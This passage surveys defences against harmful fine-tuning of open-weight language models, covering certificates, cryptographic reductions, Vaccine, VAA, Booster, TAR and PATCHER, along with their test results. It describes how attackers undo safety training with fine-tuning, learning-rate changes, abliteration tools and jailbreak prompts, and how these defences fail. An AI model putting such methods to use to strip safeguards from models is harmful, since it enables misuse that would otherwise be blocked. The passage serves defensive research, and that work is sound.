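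The experiments in the same paper suggest that they do. In one, Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples with a penalty for moving the weights away from their safe starting point. The distance from that point was 0.90 at step 60 and 0.88 at step 600, but the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%. Training had evidently reached harmful weights without moving further from the starting point. When they penalised changes in the model's internal activations instead, harmful responses rose from 12% to 59% between steps 120 and 480, while the activations stayed about the same distance from the original.

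### Proving something about every attack without listing them

A developer who cannot go through the attacks one at a time might still be able to prove a statement about all of them at once. Such a proof usually requires some property that the attacks share.

In the one-weight model from the previous section, for example, lowering the learning rate within the range 0 to 0.1 never makes an attack faster. An attack that takes 22 steps at 0.1 must therefore take at least 22 at every lower rate in that range, so one calculation gives a robust certificate for infinitely many attacks. Nobody has found a property that gives such a certificate for all feasible attacks on a large language model. Researchers in two other fields prove guarantees against attackers they cannot list, but so far their methods have not carried over to fine-tuning.

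### Certified robustness

A classifier can mislabel an image after changes too slight for a person to notice. Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a given size will make the classifier mislabel a particular image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the proof does not depend on whether any search algorithm can find a harmful change.

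A simple example is a classifier that computes a score $w \cdot x + c$ for an input $x$ and picks one of two labels by the score's sign. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the score by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. If the score is 3 and $\lVert w\rVert$ is 2, no $\delta$ shorter than 1.5 can change the label. This proves that all inputs closer than 1.5 to $x$ get the same label, without testing any of them. Deeper networks need a more complicated bound on how quickly the score can change, and if the bound is loose, the proof will fail for some safe inputs.

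A developer could try the same thing with weights. Suppose they proved that every model within distance $\rho$ of the released weights is harmless, and that no training step moves the weights by more than $m$. Any attack would then need more than $\rho/m$ steps.

The attacker chooses the learning rate, and so also chooses $m$. Someone altering an image has to keep the change small so that people don't notice it, but someone training a downloaded model has no reason to stay close to the released weights, as long as the model remains capable.

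The ball might also have to be very small. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with the distance penalty, 73% of responses were harmful at a distance of 0.88, so no valid proof could cover a ball of that radius around that model. Harmless fine-tuning without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2, so the ball would be too small to contain even an ordinary customer's training run.

In their October 2026 paper on certificates, Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee would have to limit the attacker's progress throughout every permitted training run. Measuring at release how readily the model learns is not enough, because training changes the model's internal features and it may start learning faster.

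### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptographers make claims about all efficient attackers, roughly those whose computing time stays within some bound. They do this with a reduction, a procedure that would turn any successful attack on a system into a solution to another problem that people believe is hard. In a typical example from Rogaway, anyone who could break a certain signature scheme could also factor large numbers. Many reductions only run the attack and use its output, so they work even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Rogaway also uses reductions to deal with collisions that exist but that nobody knows. A cryptographer can give explicit instructions for turning any attack on a larger system into a collision, so nobody can break the system unless they can find a collision.

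*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions of this kind for released models. It considers schemes where the developer publishes a disguised version of the weights, which people can run but ideally cannot convert back. In the simplest definition, the attacker receives the disguised weights $W'$ and wins by producing a guess $W^*$ that is close enough to the original $W$. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

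Yang and colleagues found that current schemes lacked proofs that breaking them is at least as hard as solving a well-studied hard problem. One scheme, TaylorMLP, replaces some of the weights with coefficients from a series expansion and can discourage misuse by making the model up to eight times slower. Yang and colleagues recovered the original weights from the published coefficients.

These definitions cover keeping the original weights secret or making the model slow to run. No reduction is known for resistance to harmful fine-tuning, and one would be hard to find, partly because the attacker and the legitimate user download the same open-weight model and both need to be able to train it. In encryption, by contrast, the legitimate user has a secret key that the attacker lacks.

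Allowing every "efficient" attack also gives the attacker too much computing time. In one of their definitions, Yang and colleagues had to cap computing time explicitly because the attacker could otherwise distil the released model into a faster one. Cryptographers often want the best attack to need around $2^{128}$ operations. An H100 chip performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b come to about $2^{83}$ operations. Training a comparable model from scratch therefore takes about 35 trillion times fewer operations than breaking a system that meets the cryptographic standard, and no safeguard can make obtaining a harmful model require more computation than training one from scratch.

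Stored weights also cause a problem for reductions, which would show that anyone who can break a safeguard can also solve a hard problem such as factoring large numbers. A company that already has a harmful model with the same architecture can "break" any safeguard by replacing the released weights with its own, but this doesn't help it factor numbers. A reduction could work only if the definition of a successful attack excluded cases like this.

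Even a valid reduction is only as reliable as the hard problem behind it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The companies did not name the affected systems, but said that the findings do not apply to the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. A developer who bases a safeguard on a hard problem cannot assume the safeguard is secure just because people have failed to solve the problem for decades.

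Cryptography can already protect a model in another way, by letting people use it without seeing its weights or each other's data. The proofs are sound under standard assumptions, but according to Yang and colleagues, this takes orders of magnitude more computation than running the model normally. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes cryptographic and hardware-based protections as promising but not yet demonstrated on models as large as the leading ones. Keeping the weights secret would also remove much of what people want from an open-weight model.

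### Testing against one strong attack

Without a proof, a developer might hope to find one attack strong enough to stand in for the rest. Madry and colleagues argued for something like this in 2018, for attacks on images. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image step by step to raise the classifier's loss, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted ball. They started it from many random points and kept reaching similar losses. They took this as evidence that a classifier able to withstand PGD would withstand other attacks based on gradients. Their training method approximately solves

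$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image, $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the ball. PGD does the inner maximisation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, how well this works depends on the strength of the attack, the number of random restarts, the shape of the permitted set and the capacity of the model.

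Testing a defence against one attack is not enough, because the defence can make that attack fail without making the model robust. For example, some defences made the classifier's gradients uninformative, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that attackers could easily get around this. Rosati and colleagues give this as their reason for not trying the same thing with fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues describe a long series of defences that held against a fixed attack but failed once someone designed an attack for them. More recently, the same thing has happened to defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

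Sometimes the original attack ran for too few steps. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from Carlini and others to plot an attack's success against the number of steps and to check that doubling the steps makes no difference. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Breaking a fine-tuning defence has not required an especially clever attack. Zloczower and colleagues cite an earlier study of TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in which changes to the random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule or data overturned the original conclusions. Treating any fine-tuning attack as an equivalent of PGD would require evidence that different attacks tend to reach similar results on the same model, but the comparison of Sophia and Muon shows that the results can differ widely.

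### Unskilled attackers

Most people who want to misuse an open-weight model probably can't design an attack for a particular defence, so a developer might accept that experts will succeed and try to stop everyone else. This is a reasonable aim, but the developer is then relying on a guess about who the attackers are instead of making a claim about every feasible attacker.

It also assumes that experts keep their methods to themselves. *INSEP* mentions open-source tools that automate abliteration, so people can use them without understanding how it works. An expert can also publish the modified weights, and then nobody else needs to attack the model. So a safeguard that only experts can break may stop everyone else only until one expert shares a tool or modified weights.

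How much a safeguard helps depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 people attack a model independently, and a safeguard cuts each person's chance of success from 50% to 1%. The expected number of successes falls from 500 to 10. This is a large benefit if the concern is fraud, where the damage grows with the number of fraudsters. But the chance that at least one person succeeds is still $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or more than 99.99%. If a single success could lead to a catastrophe, the safeguard helps very little. Those who succeed may also share their models with those who failed.

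Rosati and colleagues, who proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of defences, take a similar view in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*. They expect that even a defence that takes a substantial training budget to overcome would deter only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state developing weapons. They think such defences are more useful for preventing accidents, where a developer can learn a good deal by testing the training procedures that ordinary customers use.

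## Training against simulated attackers

In most defences, the developer trains the model to stay safe against a limited set of attacks, because the full set is too large to compute with. The limited set is either a few short simulated attacks or every change to the model up to some small size. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and concluded that all of them rely on a limited model of the attacker.

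### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) started this line of work in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a released model to be no more useful for a harmful task than a model with random weights, so that an attacker might as well start from scratch. Their attacker has $n$ examples of the harmful task, $D_n$, and searches a set $\mathcal{F}$ of training procedures for the one that works best. The advantage of starting from the released weights $\theta$ instead of random weights $\theta^r$ is

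$$\mathcal{E}^n(\theta) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big),$$

where $M$ measures performance on the harmful task. If the attacker can reach 85% accuracy from the released model and 80% from random weights, the advantage is five percentage points. The defender wants it to be zero or less.

Nobody can search all of $\mathcal{F}$ at every step of training, so Henderson and colleagues sampled from a smaller set that stands in for it. Their method, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps and records the harmful loss along the way. It then adjusts the original weights to raise those losses while keeping the loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ on a desired task low:

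$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_d(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_k)\Big).$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the copy after $k$ steps of the simulated attack. The simulated attacker also learns its learning rate, which makes it stronger.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The model had to remain good at identifying a person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. The researchers first changed all the pronouns to "they", because otherwise even a model with random weights could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples. The test attacker made 50 attempts with different learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and choices of frozen layers.

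When the defender's training simulated 16 steps of an attack, the actual attacker did about as well as when starting from random weights, even with up to 1,000 steps. When the training simulated no steps and only removed gender information from the model as it stood, it had no visible effect. The protection therefore depended on simulating the attack, and it lasted far longer than the simulation. But the experiment covered only one task on one tiny model, and the attacker's examples came from the same collection as the defender's. Henderson and colleagues left larger models, related datasets and other ways of adapting a model to future work.

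### What a simulated attack has to represent

Suppose a real attack $A$ runs for $T$ steps. Let $A_K$ be the same attack stopped after $K$ steps, and let $\tilde{A}$ be a $K$-step attack that the defender simulated. If $S$ is a score for how well the resulting model serves the attacker, then

$$S(A(\theta)) = S(\tilde{A}(\theta)) + \big[S(A_K(\theta)) - S(\tilde{A}(\theta))\big] + \big[S(A(\theta)) - S(A_K(\theta))\big].$$

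This is true because the added terms cancel. Training against simulated attacks reduces the first term on the right. The first bracket is the difference between the real and simulated attacks after the same number of steps, and the second is what the attacker gains by continuing. For example, after 64 steps, a simulated attack might bring a model to 28% on a test of hazardous knowledge, while a real attack with different data brings it to 33%. If the real attack reaches 60% after 500 steps, the brackets are 5 and 27 points.

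A sample of attacks can represent a whole family only if both brackets are small for every attack in the family, which means that unseen attacks must resemble the simulated ones and the protection must last beyond $K$ steps. Both conditions must hold at the released weights. The defender has fitted those weights to the simulated attacks, so evidence from an ordinary model is of limited use.

### Four loss templates

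Zloczower and colleagues sort the fifteen defences by the loss the defender minimises. All fifteen start from an ordinary alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which keeps the model both safe and useful, and they differ in what they add to it.

| Template | What the defender trains for | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | The model stays safe under small changes to its weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX |
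| Information removal | The model's activations contain little that would help with harmful tasks | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | The model has some desired property after a short attack | MLAC, Booster, TAR, AntiDote, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
| Coupling | Learning harmful behaviour damages general ability | SEAM, SDD |

LoX moves the weights further in the main directions that safety training had already moved them, with no extra training. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under bounded perturbations in their table but describe it as a simulated attack in their text, which fits its method better.

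Defences that use the same template can stop the attacker in different ways. Most simulated-attack methods are meant to keep the model from becoming harmful. CTRAP instead simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token, so that an attacker who succeeds ends up with a useless model.

### Robustness to small changes

Bounded-perturbation defences solve a problem of the form

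$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is a set of small changes and $\lambda$ sets the weight on capability. The attraction is that the defender need not guess the attacker's data or optimiser. If the maximum were exact and low enough, the model would be safe after any attack that ended inside $\Delta$. But an attacker can leave $\Delta$ by training for longer or using a higher learning rate.

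Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, apply the changes to the model's activations. They had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the activations that a model produces on its safety examples, and that more harmful data produces a larger shift. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, its output for an input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. Vaccine represents this with a perturbation $\epsilon$ added directly to the activations:

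$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta,\epsilon}(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The examples pair harmful prompts $x_i$ with safe answers $y_i$, and $\rho$ limits the total size of the perturbation across all layers. Finding the exact maximum would be difficult, so Huang and colleagues treat the loss as a straight line over this short distance. The worst perturbation then points along the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the activations:

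$$\epsilon^* = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

For example, if $g = (0.3, 0.4)$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the perturbation is $(0.06, 0.08)$ and raises the loss by about 0.05. Each training step computes $g$, adds the perturbation, and updates the weights to lower the loss with the perturbation in place. This takes two passes through the model instead of one, which roughly doubles the training time.

Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for fine-tuning services, where a customer's dataset might include a small share of harmful examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to be classified by sentiment. When 5% of the examples were harmful, 42.8% of the Vaccine model's answers to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 52.6% after ordinary safety training. When 20% were harmful, the rates were 56.6% and 60.0%.

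With no harmful examples, the figures were 42.4% and 48.6%, a difference of about six points compared with ten in the 5% case, so much of the benefit did not come from resistance to harmful data. Increasing $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 reduced harmful answers from 54.4% to 44.2%, but also reduced accuracy on the film reviews from 94.4% to 89.0%.

Vaccine treats all safety examples alike. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, found that fine-tuning makes a model forget some of them much more readily than others. Their method, VAA, begins with a rehearsal in which they fine-tune a safety-trained model on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful data. Any safety example whose answer turns harmful during the rehearsal goes into a vulnerable group, and the rest form a second group. For each group $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, VAA defines

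$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla\ell_i(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_i(\theta)\rVert}.$$

This time the perturbation is to the weights, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Training starts at $\lambda=0$, so the model first learns the safe answers. $\lambda$ then gradually increases to 1.

VAA aims to minimise the larger of the two group losses. It draws each batch from one group, choosing group $i$ with probability $q_i$, and shifts these probabilities towards the group on which the model does worse:

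$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{q_i\,e^{\eta f_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta f_j}}.$$

If $\eta = 1$ and the groups start out equally likely with losses of 1.0 and 0.5, their probabilities become about 62% and 38%. In practice, VAA measures the loss of only one group at a time and corrects for how often it samples that group.

The rehearsal is useful only if other fine-tuning runs make the model forget the same examples. Chen and colleagues compared runs on film reviews, school mathematics and news articles, each with 10% harmful data, and found substantial overlap in the forgotten examples. The overlap was also large when they changed the share of harmful data from 0% to 10% or 20%. This is some evidence that unseen attacks resemble simulated ones, at least for datasets that are mostly harmless. VAA gave lower harmfulness scores than the comparison methods on four fine-tuning tasks.

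### Simulating the attack

The other common template runs an attack during training and judges the model that comes out of it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h).$$

$D_h$ is the proxy dataset of harmful examples, and $R$ is a penalty that is low when the attacked model $\theta'$ has the property the defender wants.

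Booster simulates an attack of one harmful training step and penalises the resulting fall in harmful loss, $\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_h(\theta')$. If the step would lower the loss from 4.0 to 3.1, the penalty is 0.9, and training pushes it towards zero. The penalty covers only the first step, so the defender has to hope that the attacker's progress on later steps will also be slow.

AntiDote trains a second neural network to act as the attacker. This network takes the defended model's activations as input and produces a harmful LoRA patch. The developer alternates between improving this network and training the model to resist its patches. The simulated attacks therefore change as the defence improves, but they are limited to patches this network can produce.

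MLAC and TAR simulate several steps of ordinary fine-tuning. TAR is the best-documented attempt to do this with a large language model.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues wanted to stop Llama 3 8B from answering questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. They began with a safeguard that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. Then they repeated the following procedure 750 times:

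1. Sample an attack from a list, which fixes the data and learning rate.
2. Fine-tune the model for $K = 64$ steps according to that attack.
3. At intervals, for example every four steps, measure a safety loss on a separate batch of hazardous text and calculate its gradient at the attacked weights.
4. Return to the weights from before the attack and update them with the average of those gradients, plus a gradient that preserves general ability.

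The procedure approximately solves

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the list of training attacks and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the safety loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have hardly changed. Measuring the safety loss at several points makes one 64-step attack serve as a set of shorter attacks as well.

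Tamirisa and colleagues first chose an $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ that raises the attacker's own loss, as MLAC does, but the model learned to make that loss very high for only the first few steps, after which it fell quickly. They had more success maximising entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a completely even spread has an entropy of $\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$ and gives the same loss on any text. Training towards an even spread kept the attacker's loss high for all 64 steps.

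For refusals, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The attacker trains the model on harmful answers, and the defender trains it to prefer refusing even after the attack.

### Why TAR approximates the gradient

In the fourth step, the defender needs to know how changing the starting weights would change the safety loss 64 steps later. For an attack by plain gradient descent, the exact answer is

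$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) = \left[\prod_{t=0}^{K-1}\big(I-\eta H_t\big)\right]\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K).$$

The gradient on the right is evaluated at the attacked weights. $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $t$. It describes the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Each factor $I-\eta H_t$ gives the effect of one attack step on a small change made to the weights beforehand.

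For a model with 8 billion weights, $H_t$ has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries. Software can multiply a vector by this matrix without writing it out, but it has to work backwards through every step of the attack and needs the weights from each one. At two bytes per weight, 64 copies of the model take up about 1 TB for the weights alone. Tamirisa and colleagues had eight processors with 80 GB each, a total of 640 GB. Storing fewer copies and recalculating the others would save memory but take longer.

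TAR instead replaces every factor with the identity matrix $I$, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K).$$

This approximation treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It assumes that if the defender changes the starting weights slightly, the final weights change by exactly the same amount.

The error can be large. In the one-weight model from the hitting-time example, the curvature is 1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each attack step multiplies any change in the starting weight by 0.9. After 64 steps only about 0.1% of the change is left, but the approximation assumes that all of it remains. The approximate gradient still has the correct sign when there is only one weight. With billions of weights, the attack may erase changes in some directions and preserve them in others. The defender can then spend much of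 its effort on changes that the attacker's training undoes, and longer simulations make this problem worse.

### The attacks TAR trained on and its results

For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues trained against six attacks. Each paired one of two learning rates, 0.00002 or 0.00004, with one of three choices of data: biology text from the Pile, a large public collection; a synthetic biology dataset; or general text followed by the Pile biology text. All six used the AdamW optimiser and batches of 64, and updated every weight in the model.

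The 26 test attacks ran for 500 steps and varied more than the training attacks. They included three other optimisers, different batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, and LoRA. Two used a hazardous biology dataset absent from TAR's training. But 20 of the 26 used the same Pile biology text as the training attacks, and the tests covered only three learning rates, two of which had already been used in training.

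The table shows the percentage of hazardous-knowledge questions that each model answered correctly, where guessing gives 25%. The post-attack figures are averages over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects. LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, did best among the alternatives in all three subjects.

| Subject | Undefended model | LLMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
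|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method in the same tests. Most of the improvement came from the simulated attacks. With only the initial safeguard, the average biosecurity score after attack was 61.6%. However, the training also reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points over the three subjects. Putting less weight on the safety loss made this reduction smaller for biosecurity but raised the average biosecurity score after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

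Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biosecurity model on economics text raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its biosecurity score rose by only two points. But when the training data included hazardous material, the model tended to lose general ability too, so a user who didn't know their dataset contained such material could damage the model by accident.

TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After attacks, jailbreak prompts worked on the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any attack, they worked more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%).

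The biosecurity experiments also show that TAR's resistance depends heavily on which attacks are simulated in training. A two-stage attack that trains on general text first largely defeated an earlier version of TAR, but did much worse once Tamirisa and colleagues added it to the training list. They took this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. It also means that the original list did not adequately represent an attack made from familiar components.

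The TAR paper compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and found that longer ones kept the attacker's loss high for longer. Its first estimate of how long the protection lasts was too optimistic because the training library had overridden the random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples only in orders already used in TAR's training. With new orders, the protection was still consistent for 500 steps but became variable by 1,000. Independent researchers later broke TAR in other ways.

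### Longer attacks with PATCHER

TAR's 750 attacks of 64 steps each total 48,000 steps, and that number grows in proportion to the length of each attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which uses far fewer but longer attacks.

PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful data for 300 steps, changing all its weights. The difference between the attacked weights and the originals is the attack vector, $\delta = \theta_{\text{att}}-\theta$. PATCHER then keeps $\delta$ fixed and trains the defended model for 1,000 steps on safe responses to harmful prompts, with the loss

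$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, training gives equal weight to the model's performance with and without the attack vector. After 1,000 defence steps, PATCHER attacks the updated model to get a new vector, and it runs this cycle 15 times. Each attack takes 300 steps, so the 15 cycles use 4,500 attack steps. Running a new attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

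The paper's theoretical argument for longer simulations concerns the error in the approximate gradient, measured relative to the size of the exact one. If the real attack has $T_{\text{test}}$ steps and the simulated one has $T_{\text{train}}$, then for small learning rates the error is at most about

$$\eta\big[M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big].$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second term until the simulation is as long as the real attack. The first term remains because PATCHER, like TAR, ignores the effect of curvature on the gradient. The result also assumes plain gradient descent and identical data in the real and simulated attacks, so it explains the design but does not guarantee protection against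 a real attacker.

Experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, partly support the argument. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and improved rapidly up to 300, then more slowly. PATCHER's developers suggest that simulated and real attacks, which use different data, diverge more as they get longer. Reusing each attack vector for more steps also weakened the protection. On one set of harmful prompts, 8.8% of attempts succeeded after an attack when PATCHER replaced the vector every 200 steps, compared with 11.0% at every 500 and 18.2% at every 1,000, the setting used in the main experiments.

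The standard test attack fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Another AI model then graded the responses to three sets of harmful prompts, and only responses with the maximum harmfulness score counted as successes for the attacker. The table shows the average results across the three sets when the attacker changed one part of the attack.

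| Attack | Success after ordinary safety training (%) | Success after PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF | 55.6 | 34.6 |
| Harmful examples from Toxic-DPO | 57.5 | 48.1 |
| General instructions instead of mathematics | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Twice the learning rate | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| RMSProp optimiser | 55.7 | 44.9 |
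| DPO, then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.1 |

PATCHER cut the standard attack's success by 30 percentage points. That attack used the same learning rate and optimiser as the simulated ones and took its harmful examples from the same collection. Against the other attacks, which resembled the simulation less closely, PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training ranged from 0 to 21 points. Its protection carried over better to longer attacks. Simulations of 300 steps gave substantial protection against a 2,000-step attack, and the advantage persisted when the developers varied the number of test steps.

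PATCHER also helped on larger models, but less. For Llama 3 8B, average success after the standard attack fell from 76.8% to 46.0%. Training took a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, or about one and a half times as long if the attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors.

The measured benefit depends on which AI model grades the responses. With Qwen3-Max, which graded the main results, PATCHER reduced successful attacks by 59% in relative terms. When four other models graded responses after the standard attack, PATCHER still reduced successful attacks with all four, but by only 22% to 27%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader, the average attack success rate fell from 21.6% to 16.9%.

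The PATCHER paper acknowledges that the method remains vulnerable to certain learning rates and optimisers, and that DPO moves the weights in directions its simulated attacks do not cover. It proposes simulating attackers with a wider range of learning rates, optimisers and losses. This would probably help with the attacks in the table, but the developer would still have to guess which other attackers to include.

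## Assumptions about the attacker's data and loss

To simulate an attack, a defender needs some harmful examples and a loss to minimise on them. The real attacker will choose their own examples and loss after release. Defenders usually assume that the attacker's examples will resemble theirs, and that the attacker will minimise only prediction error on harmful responses. These assumptions make it possible to build a defence, but they leave out several kinds of people who can weaken a released model.

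### Samples, distributions and capabilities

The proxy-data assumption is that the attacker's examples come from the distribution that the defender's proxy dataset represents. A distribution here means a source of examples, together with the probability of drawing each one. If the defender has a dataset $D_{\text{def}}$ of $n$ examples and the attacker has a dataset $D_{\text{att}}$ of $m$ examples, the assumption is that some distribution $P$ satisfies

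$$D_{\text{def}} \sim P^n \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{att}} \sim P^m,$$

which means that every example in either dataset is an independent draw from $P$. The two datasets may have no examples in common.

The defender wants to block a capability, but Li and colleagues point out that a finite dataset represents one only imperfectly. Suppose a developer wants to stop an image generator from imitating Van Gogh and has 20 pictures in that style. The 20 pictures are a sample from a distribution, which might be all the pictures that one generator would produce from one prompt. The capability is painting like Van Gogh, which an attacker could also teach with museum photographs, scanned postcards or close-ups of brushwork, each with its own captions.

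A defence can fit the 20 pictures so closely that it fails against 20 new ones from the same generator. Collecting more pictures from that generator should help. But even a million more might not help if the defence holds against everything the generator produces and still fails against photographs, which have different colours, textures and resolution.

The attacker also chooses data instead of drawing it at random. Experiments with fresh examples from $P$ estimate how harmful the model becomes on average, but an attacker can try several datasets, including ones $P$ would never produce, and keep the most harmful model.

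Proxy data may be especially poor for some harms developers worry about. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* notes that datasets on subjects such as fraud are hard to find, and risky to create because they could help attackers. Its suggestions include keeping the data private and trying defences on harmless toy tasks that imitate a harmful one. Toy tasks are safer to publish, but a defence that works on them may not work on real fraud.

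### Testing a defence on unfamiliar data

The easiest test splits one dataset into two non-overlapping parts, one for building the defence and the other for attacking it. The immunization paper suggests shrinking the defender's part to see how few examples still protect the model. A defence that needs only a few examples is less likely to depend on those particular examples.

A test of cross-domain generalization uses different kinds of harm for the defence and the attack. BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, sorts its examples into 14 categories. A defender could build the defence using 13 of them and attack with the one left out, such as animal abuse. This test is fairly easy, because the omitted category comes from the same collection and has much the same style as the rest. Building the defence with toxic comments and attacking with harmful questions and answers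 would be a harder test, because the format changes as well.

Neither test can confirm the assumption for every dataset an attacker might use, but they show whether a defence depends on particular examples or subjects. An attack that uses the defender's own data can't show this.

### Protecting image generators with IMMA and MIMA

Image generators are well suited to studying proxy data because fine-tuning on a few pictures is enough to teach them a new style or object. Zheng and Yeh (2023) designed *IMMA* to make such fine-tuning fail for a chosen concept.

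Their method applies to text-to-image diffusion models. To train such a model, the software adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a picture $x$, producing a noisy picture $x_t$. The model then predicts the noise from $x_t$ and a representation $c$ of the text description. The loss is

$$L(x, c; \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon\rVert^2\big],$$

where $t$ sets the amount of noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $w_t$ is a weight. A model that predicts the noise well can start from pure noise and remove it in stages to produce a new picture.

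IMMA searches for weights from which an attacker's fine-tuning goes badly:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L(x_{\text{def}}, c; \theta, \phi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} L(x_{\text{sim}}, c; \theta, \phi).$$

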